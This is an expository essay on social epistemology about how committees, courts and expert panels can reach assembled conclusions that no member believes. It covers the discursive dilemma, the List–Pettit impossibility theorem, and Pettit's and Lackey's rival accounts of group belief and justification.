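# Justified Group Belief in Conclusions That No Member Believes

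## How a group can reach a conclusion that no member believes

Committees, courts and expert panels issue judgments in their own name, and many of the questions they face have parts. To decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, for example, a court must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant's conduct breached it. A group can vote on the parts and work out the answer from the results, without voting on the answer itself. An answer reached this way is an *assembled conclusion*. A *contributor* is anyone or anything whose judgment on some part of the question goes into that conclusion. Contributors are usually people, but some AI systems now answer questions by the same method, with software components as the contributors.

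A group can assemble a conclusion that none of its contributors believes. This raises three questions: whether the group itself believes the conclusion, whether it could be justified in believing it, and whether an outsider should accept it on the group's word. These questions belong to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief among people who depend on one another for information. Much of the precise work on them comes from the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies ways of combining people's yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into a single set of group judgments.

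### Three premises and three members

Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives the plainest case. The employees who jointly own a company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. After talking it over, three employees judge as follows.

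| | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard be effective? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we forgo the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

If the chairperson holds a vote on each condition, each passes two to one and the group is logically committed to the sacrifice, even though all three employees would vote against it if asked about it directly. Each employee reasons correctly, rejecting one condition and therefore the sacrifice that depends on it. The group still accepts every condition because a different pair of employees forms each majority (A and C on the danger, B and C on the guard, A and B on the pay).

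Giving up pay is a decision rather than a belief, but it depends on the factual proposition that all three conditions hold. The votes on the conditions commit the group to that proposition, even though every member thinks it is false.

Under majority voting, a group needs at least three premises to reach a conclusion that no member believes. An earlier version of the employees' story, in Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), has only two conditions, the danger and the guard, and employee C accepts both and wants the sacrifice. With two premises, some member always accepts both, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. More generally, a consistent member who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. If all *n* members reject the conclusion, there are at least *n* rejections spread over the *m* premises, so at least one premise is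 rejected by *n*/*m* members or more. So if more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the members support each premise, somebody accepts them all. This threshold is a half for two premises and two thirds for three, which is exactly the support each premise has among the employees. For ten premises it is nine tenths, so ten people could pass each premise by nine votes to one even though none of them believes the conclusion.

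If three people judge three premises independently, each saying yes with the same probability *p*, the pattern in the table occurs with probability 6[*p*²(1 − *p*)]³, which never exceeds about 2 per cent. In a large group of independent judges, the pattern practically disappears, since at least one member will almost certainly accept all the premises. Real colleagues do not judge independently, and a group in which each profession distrusts a different premise might show the pattern regularly. Still, a group is more likely to reach a conclusion that no member believes when the argument is long and has many premises, or when nobody has to judge the whole.

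### The discursive dilemma in committees and courts

Most of the literature uses a milder case. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, the political theorist Christian List describes an expert committee that has to report on air pollution in a big city. Let *p* be the proposition that the average level of fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and let *q* be the proposition that residents have a significantly increased risk of respiratory disease. Then *p* → *q* is the proposition that if the level is that high, residents have that increased risk.

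| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the particle level above 50 micrograms (*p*)? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would a level that high put residents at increased risk (*p* → *q*)? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are residents at increased risk (*q*)? | Yes | No | No | No |

This is a *discursive dilemma*, in which majorities accept the premises but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit prefers "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice. It can follow the majority on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and overrule the majority on at least one issue. Here expert 1 believes the conclusion, so if the committee reports that residents are at risk, a critic can complain that it has sided with one member against two. In the pay case, no member of the company believes the conclusion.

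Legal scholars, who described this pattern before philosophers did, call it the *doctrinal paradox*. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) illustrates it with three judges deciding a contract case. One judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, another finds only a breach, and the third finds only a valid contract. A majority therefore supports each element of liability, but two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable.

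This happens in real courts. *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes an antitrust appeal in which a property company, Hanover Realty, sued the owner of a supermarket for obstructing a rival store with baseless legal challenges. The three judges had to decide whether Hanover had standing to sue and whether the defendant was immune. Judge Fuentes thought that Hanover had standing and the defendant had no immunity. Judge Greenberg agreed about standing but thought the defendant was immune. Judge Ambro thought that the defendant had no immunity but that Hanover lacked standing. Two of the three would therefore have ruled for the defendant if they had been deciding alone, but the court ruled for Hanover. Ambro cast the deciding vote. Although he disagreed with his colleagues about standing, he treated their view as the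 court's holding and went on to decide immunity, explaining that it was "significant that we are not acting alone". Greenberg dissented, arguing that a panel should reach the result that follows from its members' independent views. He pointed out that federal appeals courts have long counted judges' views on the outcome rather than on the separate issues.

Ambro voted for a result he would have rejected on his own, so a count of votes on a conclusion can overstate how many people believe it.

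The law has not settled the disagreement between Ambro and Greenberg. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, proposed that judges discuss which method to use and take a "metavote" on it, weighing among other things whether the outcome or the rationale matters more in the case at hand. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, have argued that many courts can avoid this choice. The Supreme Court of Canada, their main example, publishes dissents and separate concurring opinions, so the judges' votes on the issues can continue to shape the law even when they support a different outcome. This seems right for such courts, but it depends on the practice of publishing disagreement, and Rich and Knowlton note that Italian courts do not do this. They also grant that the majority's views on the premises may not cohere with its vote on the outcome, but they deny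 that this incoherence hurts a court as it would hurt other groups.

### Three procedures

The two chairpersons in the pay case followed different rules. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the group decides each premise, usually by majority, and derives the conclusion from the results. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, each member works out the conclusion alone and the group votes only on the conclusion. The air-pollution committee would announce that residents are at risk if it used the premise-based procedure, and that they are not if it used the conclusion-based one.

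The premise-based procedure can also lead a group to reject a conclusion that every member accepts. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but two of the three legislators reject each one. A legislature that decides reason by reason must therefore conclude that the habitat should not be protected, even though all its members think it should be.

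List gives two figures for how often the two procedures disagree when a conclusion depends on two premises and the group grows large. If every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, the procedures disagree in a quarter of cases. If we instead assume complete uncertainty about how likely members are to make each judgment, the expected frequency is one eighth. Both figures are calculated from assumed ignorance, not from data on real committees, and List claims only that they give reason to take the dilemma seriously.

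Premise-based results also depend on which propositions the group treats as premises. If the air-pollution experts vote on *p* and *q* and derive the rest, they accept *p*, reject *q*, and must therefore reject *p* → *q*. If they vote on *q* and *p* → *q* instead, with the same individual judgments, they must conclude that the particle level is below the threshold. The measurements and the physiology are natural premises in this example, but List and Pettit (2002) observe in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that people often disagree about which propositions are basic, and that one person's conclusion may be another's premise.

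A *distributed premise-based procedure* adds a division of labour: only the contributors assigned to a premise judge it. An engineer might assess the guard and an accountant the cost. The choice of specialists therefore also matters. If the three employees keep the same opinions and each judges a different condition, there are six ways to assign the conditions. The group approves the sacrifice in only two of them, where every employee judges a condition that he or she accepts.

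### Rejecting, suspending judgment and never considering

Members can fail to believe a conclusion in three ways. The employees *reject* theirs, meaning that they have thought about it and believe its negation. A person may also *suspend judgment*, considering the question without deciding either way, or may *never have considered* the question.

On the air-pollution committee, expert 3 thinks that the particle level is below the threshold and that a level above it would cause disease. These views don't settle whether the residents are at increased risk, because something else might be making them ill. Expert 3 answers no in the table, but an expert with the same view of the premises could consistently decline to answer. List acknowledges that the committee might have to strengthen its premises before they settle the question either way. Formal models tend to hide the possibility of suspending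 judgment. List and Pettit rule it out by assuming that each member accepts either the proposition or its negation on every issue. They do distinguish dissent, which is saying no to a proposition, from denial, which is judging it false by saying yes to its negation.

In distributed procedures, some contributors have never considered the conclusion. List describes something close to these procedures in the experiments at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, where many researchers and technicians divide the work and expertise. A technician who vouches for a detector's calibration does not need an opinion on the finding that the detector helps establish, and may not know what the finding is.

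Whether a group's belief is justified may depend on why its members don't share it. If three employees think a conclusion is false, their disbelief gives some apparent reason to doubt it. Three specialists who have never considered the whole question give no such reason, because their lack of a view has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. Suspended judgment is harder to interpret, since the evidence may be thin or the member may have seen only some of it. A philosopher could therefore accept that the specialists' group is justified in believing its conclusion but deny that the employees' group is.

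### The impossibility theorem

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this difficulty while meeting three modest-looking conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and logically in order.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

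The theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. No rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee that such a group's judgments will be complete (the group takes a side on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from its judgments).

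List and Pettit give a formal proof, but a group of three illustrates the reason. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group must treat propositions with equally many supporters the same way. Suppose one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the last accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it did not accept. The argument extends to any larger odd-sized group by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In an even-sized group, suppose half the members accept both P and Q and half accept neither. Then "P and Q" and its negation have equal support, so the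 group must either contradict itself by accepting both or leave the question open.

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity because the members vote on the premises, but the conclusion follows from those results by logic, whatever the members think of it. The distributed version also gives up anonymity, since only the specialists' votes count on each premise. Other groups give up different conditions. They can talk until the troublesome combinations of opinion disappear, which gives up universal domain, or they can leave questions open. Under a unanimity rule, for example, the three employees would reject the pay sacrifice and have no collective view on the danger, the guard or the loss.

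The theorem rules out meeting all of its conditions at once, but it does not force any group to hold a conclusion that no member believes. A group that decides the conclusion by majority vote will never hold such a conclusion, as long as its members vote as they believe. But many groups have reason to stand by their premises. A court has to give grounds for its rulings, and a committee has to answer for its earlier statements. Pettit also holds that groups that hold themselves to their premises in this way have minds of their own.

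### Being justified and being consistent

The theorem is about consistency, but a group can be consistent without having any good grounds for its conclusions, so discussing those grounds requires separate terms.

A *justified belief* is one that a person holds on good enough epistemic grounds, even if it turns out to be false. A traveller who reads on the station board that the train leaves at ten past nine is justified in believing it, even if the operator has just cancelled the train. *Evidence* is information that bears on whether something is true. For example, a wet pavement is evidence of rain. A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Someone who infers rain from the wet pavement, and then learns that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by, should be less confident that it rained.

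*Reliability* is a tendency to get things right. Positive reliability is the chance of accepting a proposition if it is true, and negative reliability is the chance of not accepting it if it is false. List gives the example of a medical test that comes out negative for every patient. It never gives a false positive, so its negative reliability is perfect, but it never detects the disease, so its positive reliability is zero. A voting procedure can also have high positive reliability and low negative reliability, or the reverse.

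Judgments are consistent if they could all be true together, whether or not any of them is true or supported by evidence. A committee that tossed a coin for each premise and then drew the conclusion correctly would be consistent, but it would have no justification for any of its judgments. Arguably, judgments can also be justified without being consistent. A careful historian has good grounds for each statement in a long book, but experience with other long books also gives the historian good grounds for believing that at least one of the statements is wrong. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to say which of them the historian ought not to hold.

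The air-pollution example shows that consistency is not enough to determine whether residents are at risk, which is what the city wants to know. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee holds that the particle level is high, that such a level causes disease, and that residents are at risk. If it adopted expert 3's opinions instead, it would hold that the level is not high and that residents are not at risk. Both sets of judgments are consistent, so to choose between them the city would need evidence about the air and the disease, and about how well these experts judge such matters.

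## Whether such a conclusion is a belief of the group

Whether a group can believe a conclusion that most or all of its members reject depends on what a group's belief is. The air-pollution committee reports that residents are at risk, though two of its three experts disagree, and in the pay case all three employees reject the conclusion. It is still natural to say that the committee believes what it reports.

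The simplest theory is that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held this view in the 1970s, arguing that talk of a group's mental states was a metaphorical way of summing up the states of individuals. If he was right, neither the committee nor the group of employees believes its assembled conclusion. Pettit disagrees because he thinks a group's beliefs depend on how it reasons and acts.

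### Collectivizing reason

Pettit starts with groups that have a purpose, such as political parties, trade unions or friends arranging a holiday. Their members have to judge what they can do and which means will work. A tug-of-war team can do this without discussion, but most groups have to talk, and over time they build up a record of judgments. Sooner or later they face an issue on which that record allows only one consistent answer, but a majority may vote for a different one.

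Suppose a party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. Member A opposes a tax rise and wants to spend more on defence and less on everything else. Member B also opposes a tax rise, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. Member C would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but majorities favour more defence spending, more spending elsewhere and no tax rise, which together would require borrowing. This can happen even if the members never agreed on their reasons in March or June, so a group cannot avoid the problem just by never voting on reasons.

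Pettit argues that the party cannot let all three votes stand. Actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all advance the same purpose, and a party that announced such a programme would become a laughing-stock. The party could reverse an earlier decision, and sometimes it should, but nobody would take it seriously if it did so whenever a majority found its commitments inconvenient. It must therefore often let its past judgments settle new questions, even when most members now disagree. Pettit calls this *collectivizing reason*, meaning that the group makes its own judgments consistent instead of relying on each member to be consistent.

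This argument concerns what groups need in order to be effective and credible, and Pettit accepts that they sometimes tolerate inconsistencies. He needs a further argument to show that a group that collectivizes reason has beliefs. He relies on the widely held view that something has beliefs and intentions only if it manages them in a broadly rational way. If it believes that *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must come to believe *q* or give up one of its other beliefs. It must also tend to abandon beliefs when the evidence turns against them, and to act on what it believes and wants. A group that follows the latest majority on every issue may fail to do this, even if its members all know and accept the rule. A group that collectivizes reason generally succeeds, at least on matters that concern its purpose. After the employees have voted on the three conditions, their chairperson can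 announce that the group intends to forgo the pay rise. The group will then act on that intention, although no individual employee had it when the votes came in.

Pettit argues that when such a group behaves as if it had beliefs, we have no good reason to think it merely appears to have them. Few philosophers now think that minds require some special mental material, since there is nothing inherently mental about brain tissue. A group's judgments can get their content from the words its members use, although some philosophers hold that beliefs get theirs from natural selection or training. Pettit also denies that a group mind is mysterious, because if we copied all the members' judgments and their dispositions to follow the procedure, we would copy the group's judgments too.

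The resulting mind is limited, and Pettit himself calls such groups persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Such a group has no perception or memory of its own, and it forms views only on its own business. It also lacks degrees of belief, so the employees' group cannot hold its conclusion more tentatively than it holds the three premises.

### Reconsidering the premises

In 2003 Pettit expected purposive groups to follow something like the premise-based procedure in most cases, but Townsend (2013) reports in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that he later objected to rules that work mechanically. When people notice that their beliefs imply something further, the rational response may be to give up one of those beliefs, which a group cannot do if it always derives the conclusion from its earlier judgments.

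Pettit instead favours a *straw vote*. The group votes provisionally, looks for inconsistencies, considers all the ways of removing them, and then votes on which revision to make. In the pay case, the employees would discover that they were about to approve a sacrifice that none of them wanted, and they could withdraw their support for one of the conditions. They might not agree on which one, since A would presumably want to reject the claim about the guard, B the claim about the danger, and C the claim that the loss of pay is bearable. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, notes a related limitation. When there are three or more possible revisions, majorities may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

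If the employees kept the assembled conclusion after such a review, it would have a better claim to be the group's considered view, because it would no longer be just the output of a rule they adopted before they knew the result.

### Whether the group is a rational agent

Townsend asks who does the collectivizing. Pettit holds that group agents are "made, not born", but a group that makes itself rational seems to need to be an agent already. Pettit answers that the members do it together as individuals. Each intends that they promote a common purpose and intends to play a part because the others have similar intentions, and all of them are aware of this. They can then act jointly to set up goals, a stock of judgments and procedures for adding to it.

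Townsend accepts that this explains why members would want the group to be consistent, but not how they make it consistent. He argues that someone who thinks and acts for the group is part of its machinery, and that nobody can intend beforehand to play that role. He also thinks straw votes make the difficulty worse. Pettit treats an individual's reasoning as something the whole person does, which suggests that reasoning by straw vote is something an existing group agent does. Townsend tentatively proposes that a group becomes an agent partly because outsiders treat it as one.

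People seem able to intend to play this role, since they join committees knowing that they will sometimes have to carry out decisions they voted against. Even if Townsend is right about how group agents begin, his objection does not show that a court with established procedures has no beliefs.

In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) focuses more on the members. In his example, three colleagues decide whether to take the train from the airport by voting on whether it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each condition wins a majority, but every colleague thinks they should not take the train. If they board it anyway, each acts against his or her own judgment, so the group is rational only because its members act irrationally. If instead each has a good reason to comply, such as wanting the group to stick to its decisions, the members are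 rational too. But their individual intentions then seem to explain everything the group does, so there is no need to suppose that it has a mind.

How serious this problem is depends on the reason for believing in group minds. A social scientist who found them useful for explaining events could tolerate some irrationality in the members, but Roth doubts that any such theory is strong enough to overcome people's resistance to group minds. If the argument is that participants can see for themselves that they need to collectivize reason, as the example of the political party suggests, the participants' own reasoning must be sound.

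Pettit gives part of an answer. He says that individuals always decide whether to act in the group's name or their own, and he mentions that groups can offer incentives to comply. Roth replies that Pettit gives no clear argument that complying is rational, and that incentives would again let us explain the group's behaviour through its members' intentions.

Judge Ambro's vote in the Hanover case seems to fit Roth's second description. His reason for treating his colleagues' view on standing as the court's view helps to explain the ruling. But it doesn't follow that the ruling expressed what he or most of the panel would have concluded alone. Roth's argument therefore weakens the case for group minds as an extra explanation of behaviour, but it leaves a difference between what the court held and what its members thought.

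Flanagan grants that groups have attitudes but denies that these are fully rational. We can find out what a person thinks by asking, without knowing about their neurons. But a group cannot speak for itself, so its spokesperson has to work out its view from the members' views. Flanagan infers that we can identify a group's attitude only if some rule connects it to the members' attitudes. Since the rules people use do not always produce rational sets of attitudes, some of the attitudes we attribute to a group will not fit its other attitudes.

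Flanagan's main example is courts. Lawyers attribute a decision to a court when most of its judges vote for it, even if the published opinions show that majorities reject the reasons for it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, a 1949 case about the reach of the federal courts, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions need to meet only minimal standards, such as not preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

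The premise-based procedure is also a rule, so Flanagan's argument doesn't rule out that a group using it holds an assembled conclusion. He thinks a group that applies the rule mechanically is merely consistent, because it hasn't reflected on which judgment to revise. A straw vote would involve that reflection, but Flanagan says we don't generally attribute attitudes to groups on that basis. His point is most damaging to the claim that we already treat groups as rational in the way people are.

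### How later courts treat Supreme Court decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests that claim against citations of the US Supreme Court, using cases in which most justices supported a general rationale for the ruling but disagreed about why it held. For example, five of the nine justices might accept a rationale, three because of one premise and two because of another, so that neither premise has majority support. The paper predicts that if later judges treat the Court as a rational agent with a complete set of reasons, they will give the premises as much authority as the rationale. If they attribute to the Court only what most justices supported, they will give the rationale more authority.

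The researchers started with a catalogue of 146 discursive dilemmas from 1946 to 2010, five of which had the right structure. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to search for more cases and checked its suggestions by hand. This gave them 16 cases, two of which were too recent for the citation database. For the other 14, they used GPT-5, another OpenAI model, to classify later references to the rationale and the premises as positive, negative or neutral. They left out the neutral references and compared average scores within each case, so that differences between cases would not distort the result.

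| Comparison with the majority's rationale | Rationale scored higher | Rationale scored lower | Tied | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise in the plurality opinion, which announced the judgment | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 |
| Premise in the concurring opinion | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 |

Both differences were statistically significant when tested separately (p just under 0.04 for the plurality's premise and about 0.01 for the concurrence's). But the rationale scored higher than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases, and a joint test was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.073). The differences are also small. If a positive reference counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a gap of 0.034 means the share of positive references was less than two percentage points higher.

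*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that legal practice treats the Court's views as reducible to those of its members. That is a lot to conclude from 14 cases and a modest effect, and the cases also differ in structure from the pay case. In the pay case, a majority accepts each premise but nobody accepts the conclusion, whereas in the Supreme Court cases a majority accepts the rationale but the premises lack support. The results suggest that later judges are somewhat reluctant to attribute unpopular premises to the Court, which is only indirect evidence about unpopular conclusions. The Court also lets majorities decide outcomes even when their reasons conflict, so it may not be collectivizing reason in these cases. Pettit's argument would then give no reason to expect the Court to have a unified set of beliefs.

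### Lackey's account and the problem of group lies

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey denies that a group's beliefs can be as independent of its members' beliefs as Pettit allows. On the account in her 2021 book, which Dunn reviews in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a group believes a proposition if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the combined bases of their beliefs are not substantively incoherent. Operative members are those whose attitudes help determine what the group believes.

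The employees' group fails the first condition because no employee believes the conclusion. A group of specialists who have never considered the conclusion fails for the same reason. The air-pollution committee is harder to classify because one expert in three believes that residents are at risk, and it is unclear whether one in three is a significant percentage.

Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance theories of group belief is that they would make it too easy for a company to escape the charge of lying. On these theories, a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as the group's view. The tobacco company Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes, and to lie one must at least say something while believing it to be false. But if its board agreed to treat cigarettes as safe, the company would believe that they were safe, and its public statements would be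 sincere. Dunn finds this objection compelling and agrees with Lackey that the problem arises because joint acceptance makes group belief too voluntary.

Lackey extends the argument to premise-based accounts, on the grounds that a group could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn disagrees, because a group's charter might fix the rule, and the inputs to the rule are what its members actually believe. Such a group can hold a conclusion that no member believes, but it cannot choose that conclusion at will.

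Dunn's reply works well for a court, where the law largely determines the premises, but less well for a board that can choose its own agenda. Directors who know that cigarettes are dangerous could look for premises that each have honest majority support and together imply that cigarettes are safe. Such premises might be hard to find, but a board that found them could claim to be sincere. The straw vote raises a similar worry, since a group that can inspect a conclusion before deciding which judgment to revise has more control over what it ends up believing.

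Lackey's own account also has a strange consequence in the pay case. All three employees believe that the conditions for the sacrifice are not all met. Their reasons are that the guard would not work, that the danger is slight and that the loss would be unbearable, which could all be true together. The group therefore seems to satisfy Lackey's conditions for believing that the sacrifice is not warranted. If the chairperson announces on the group's behalf that it is warranted, the group says something that it believes to be false. Yet a chairperson who openly reports where the votes led does not seem dishonest. Lackey could answer that lying requires something more, such as an aim to deceive.

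Lackey has another objection to premise-based accounts, which Dunn illustrates with a department choosing whom to hire. Half the members favour a candidate because they think she is the best researcher and teacher. The other half favour her because they think she is the worst and they want to ruin the department. If the department believes that she is the best hire, it is unclear whether evidence of her excellent teaching supports that belief or undermines it. The members would also have trouble using the belief to make plans. Lackey calls this *base fragility* and counts it against any account that allows such a belief.

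Dunn thinks Lackey's account has the same problem. He imagines security advisers who all believe that a country is stable, some mainly because its economy is healthy and others mainly because its politics are calm. These reasons are compatible, so her account allows the advisers to have a group belief. But if the economy declines while the politics stay calm, it is again unclear what happens to the belief. If this were enough to rule out a group belief, groups would have very few beliefs, because their members rarely hold the same view for exactly the same reasons.

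### Belief and acceptance

A philosopher who shares Lackey's intuitions can still say that the employees have reached a collective view by *accepting* the conclusion without believing it. To accept a proposition, in this sense, is to adopt it as a basis for reasoning and action. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. People can decide to accept something for practical reasons, but they generally cannot decide to believe it.

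Assembled conclusions resemble acceptance in some ways. The group gets them from a procedure it chose partly to keep its credibility, and uses them only for its own business. But the employees don't choose to adopt this conclusion. They vote on the conditions according to what they believe, and the conclusion follows from their votes. If an inspection showed that the danger was slight, they would vote differently and the group would drop the conclusion. In this respect, their conclusion is more like a belief than the tobacco board's decision to treat cigarettes as safe is.

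Whether we call the group's attitude belief or acceptance affects what else we can say about the group. If joint acceptance is not belief, a company can lie by asserting something that its board has agreed to accept. And if knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers think, a group that merely accepts a conclusion does not know it. The standards of justification may differ too, because practical considerations can justify acceptance. A court may be right to accept that a defendant is not liable because the claimant has failed to meet the burden of proof, even if the defendant probably did cause the harm.

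It matters less to the city that commissioned the air-pollution report whether the committee believes or only accepts that residents are at risk. Either way, the city can ask what evidence the experts had for each premise and whether that evidence makes the conclusion likely to be true.

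## Accounts on which members must believe the conclusion

On Lackey's *Group Epistemic Agent Account*, a group can be justified in believing something only if some of its members are justified in believing it too. If she is right, no evidence for the premises could justify the employees' group in believing that it should forgo the pay rise. She set out the account in a 2016 paper, which Dunn notes is reprinted as the second chapter of her 2021 book.

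### Lackey's two conditions

On this account, a group justifiedly believes a proposition *p* if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. A significant percentage of the group's operative members (a) justifiedly believe *p*, and (b) do so on bases that form a coherent set of beliefs when we add them together.
2. Suppose the members disclosed all the evidence relevant to *p* and deliberated about it rationally, as their epistemic duties as individuals and as a group require. No further evidence would then emerge that, added to the bases of their beliefs, leaves *p* insufficiently probable.

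Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, quotes Lackey as saying that a "significant percentage" can range from a single dictatorial member to the whole membership.

On Lackey's account, only the beliefs of operative members count, a restriction that Simion (2022) doubts in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups'*. She imagines a country, Darmania, where nearly everybody knows that there are no witches, but the superstitious king and his tiny government believe in them for no good reason. It seems right that Darmanians know there are no witches, even though the king and his government, who are the operative members, don't believe it. Lackey could answer that a whole population is too loosely connected to be a group, but Simion thinks that similar cases arise for structured groups such as philosophy departments.

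The members must also *justifiedly believe* *p*, which takes more than having good evidence for it. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, notes that Lackey means the justification of beliefs people actually hold. Someone who has every reason to believe a proposition but never puts the reasons together has justification *for* believing it, but does not have a justified belief.

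Condition 2 covers evidence that would undermine the members' grounds. Suppose 100 museum guards all justifiedly believe that a man stole a painting. Their grounds are compatible, but for each ground, some guard has information that defeats it. For example, one guard might have heard a deep voice, while another knows that the voice came from a radio. Lackey thinks the guards as a group are not justified, because full disclosure would leave them without good grounds.

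The reference to duties extends the condition to evidence the members should have had. In an example Silva adapts from Lackey, three detectives spend ten minutes investigating the suspected theft of a painting and find strong evidence that it was stolen. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. They knew they could easily look further, so their group is not justified in believing that the painting was stolen.

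### Strong evidence without believers

None of the three employees believes that the sacrifice is right, so the group fails condition 1(a) however low we set the percentage. It would still fail if the employees had better evidence. Suppose employee A has an inspector's report that proves the danger, B has accounts that prove that the loss of pay is bearable, and C has test results that prove that the guard is effective. Each employee rejects one of these three claims only because they haven't seen a colleague's document. Full disclosure would establish all three claims, so the group meets condition 2. Yet on Lackey's account it has no justified belief in the conclusion until the employees share the documents and change their minds. Combined with Pettit's theory of group belief, this account implies that the group believes the conclusion without justification.

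Koscholke thinks cases like this refute condition 1. In his example, the founder of a lemonade company protects its secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as the company has employees. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second employee only that if the first character is such-and-such, the second is such-and-such, and she gives each later employee a similar conditional about the next character. No employee can work out the last character alone, but their combined information entails it and so gives it a probability of 1. Koscholke argues that the group knows the password, since the group could answer questions about it and properly act on it. If so, the group justifiedly believes something about the last character that no employee believes.

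Lackey's 2014 distinction between being in a position to know something and actually knowing it suggests a reply. If an unopened letter on my desk contains a friend's confession to a crime, I am in a position to know about the crime, but I don't know about it yet. Similarly, she says, the scientific community does not know of a discovery reported in a journal article that no living scientist has read. Koscholke objects that people know some things they have never accessed. Anyone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or some other arbitrary claim is true, even if they have never thought of that claim.

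This objection seems weak, because a person can draw that inference alone and instantly, whereas the employees would have to pool what they know. But Lackey's distinction does not rule out group belief in assembled conclusions, which the group has already derived. Suppose each employee types their piece of information into a sealed machine, which works out the password and opens the safe without displaying it. The password is then no longer like a confession in an unopened letter, but no employee believes anything about its last character.

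### Why Lackey requires members to believe

Lackey's main reason for condition 1(a) is that groups could otherwise choose their evidence. She directs the argument at theories on which a group's reasons are whatever its members jointly accept as its reasons. In a 2015 article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she imagined that everyone at Philip Morris knows how dangerous smoking is but refuses, for financial reasons, to accept this as a reason for the company to print warning labels. The company's only remaining evidence might then be a few small, reliably conducted studies whose subjects happened not to develop lung cancer. On these theories, the company would be justified in believing that smoking is safe, which Lackey calls absurd. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* discusses a companion case in which the members jointly accept that the scientists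 are all liars, and so give the company a reason to dismiss their results.

Lackey concludes that justification loses any connection with the truth if members can produce it at will. Individuals cannot simply choose what evidence they have. She argues that a group cannot choose its evidence either if its justification must come from its members' justified beliefs.

This is a good argument for some link between a group's justification and its members' contact with the facts, but the members' evidence for the premises could provide that link. The employees vote on the danger, the guard and the loss of pay according to evidence that none of them chose. A dishonest group could still rig the list of premises, but restricting how groups choose premises would prevent that without requiring anyone to believe the conclusion.

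Simion reports another argument of Lackey's. If a group knows something, it should be able to act on it, but Lackey holds that groups act only through their members, and that members cannot properly act on something they do not know. Simion replies that each member may contribute part of an action that none of them could properly perform alone, as the lemonade company's employees would when opening the safe. The chairperson in the pay case doesn't need to believe the conclusion either. Knowing what the group decided seems enough for the chairperson to order the guard on its behalf.

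### The museum guards

Condition 1(b), on coherent bases, rests on a case that reverses the pay case. Each of 100 museum guards justifiedly believes that one of the guards is planning to steal a famous painting. Guards 1 to 20 believe this because they have evidence that only Albert is planning the theft. Guards 21 to 40 have evidence that only Bernard is, and the remaining guards suspect others. All the guards accept the conclusion, but if the rest also divide into groups of 20, each with a different suspect, then each ground for it is rejected by 80 guards. The guards are in the same position as List's legislators, who agree on protecting the habitat but not on why.

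The philosopher Alvin Goldman seems to have introduced the museum guard example in a 2014 essay on group justification. Lackey set her version in a prison in her 2015 article, then in a museum again in her later work.

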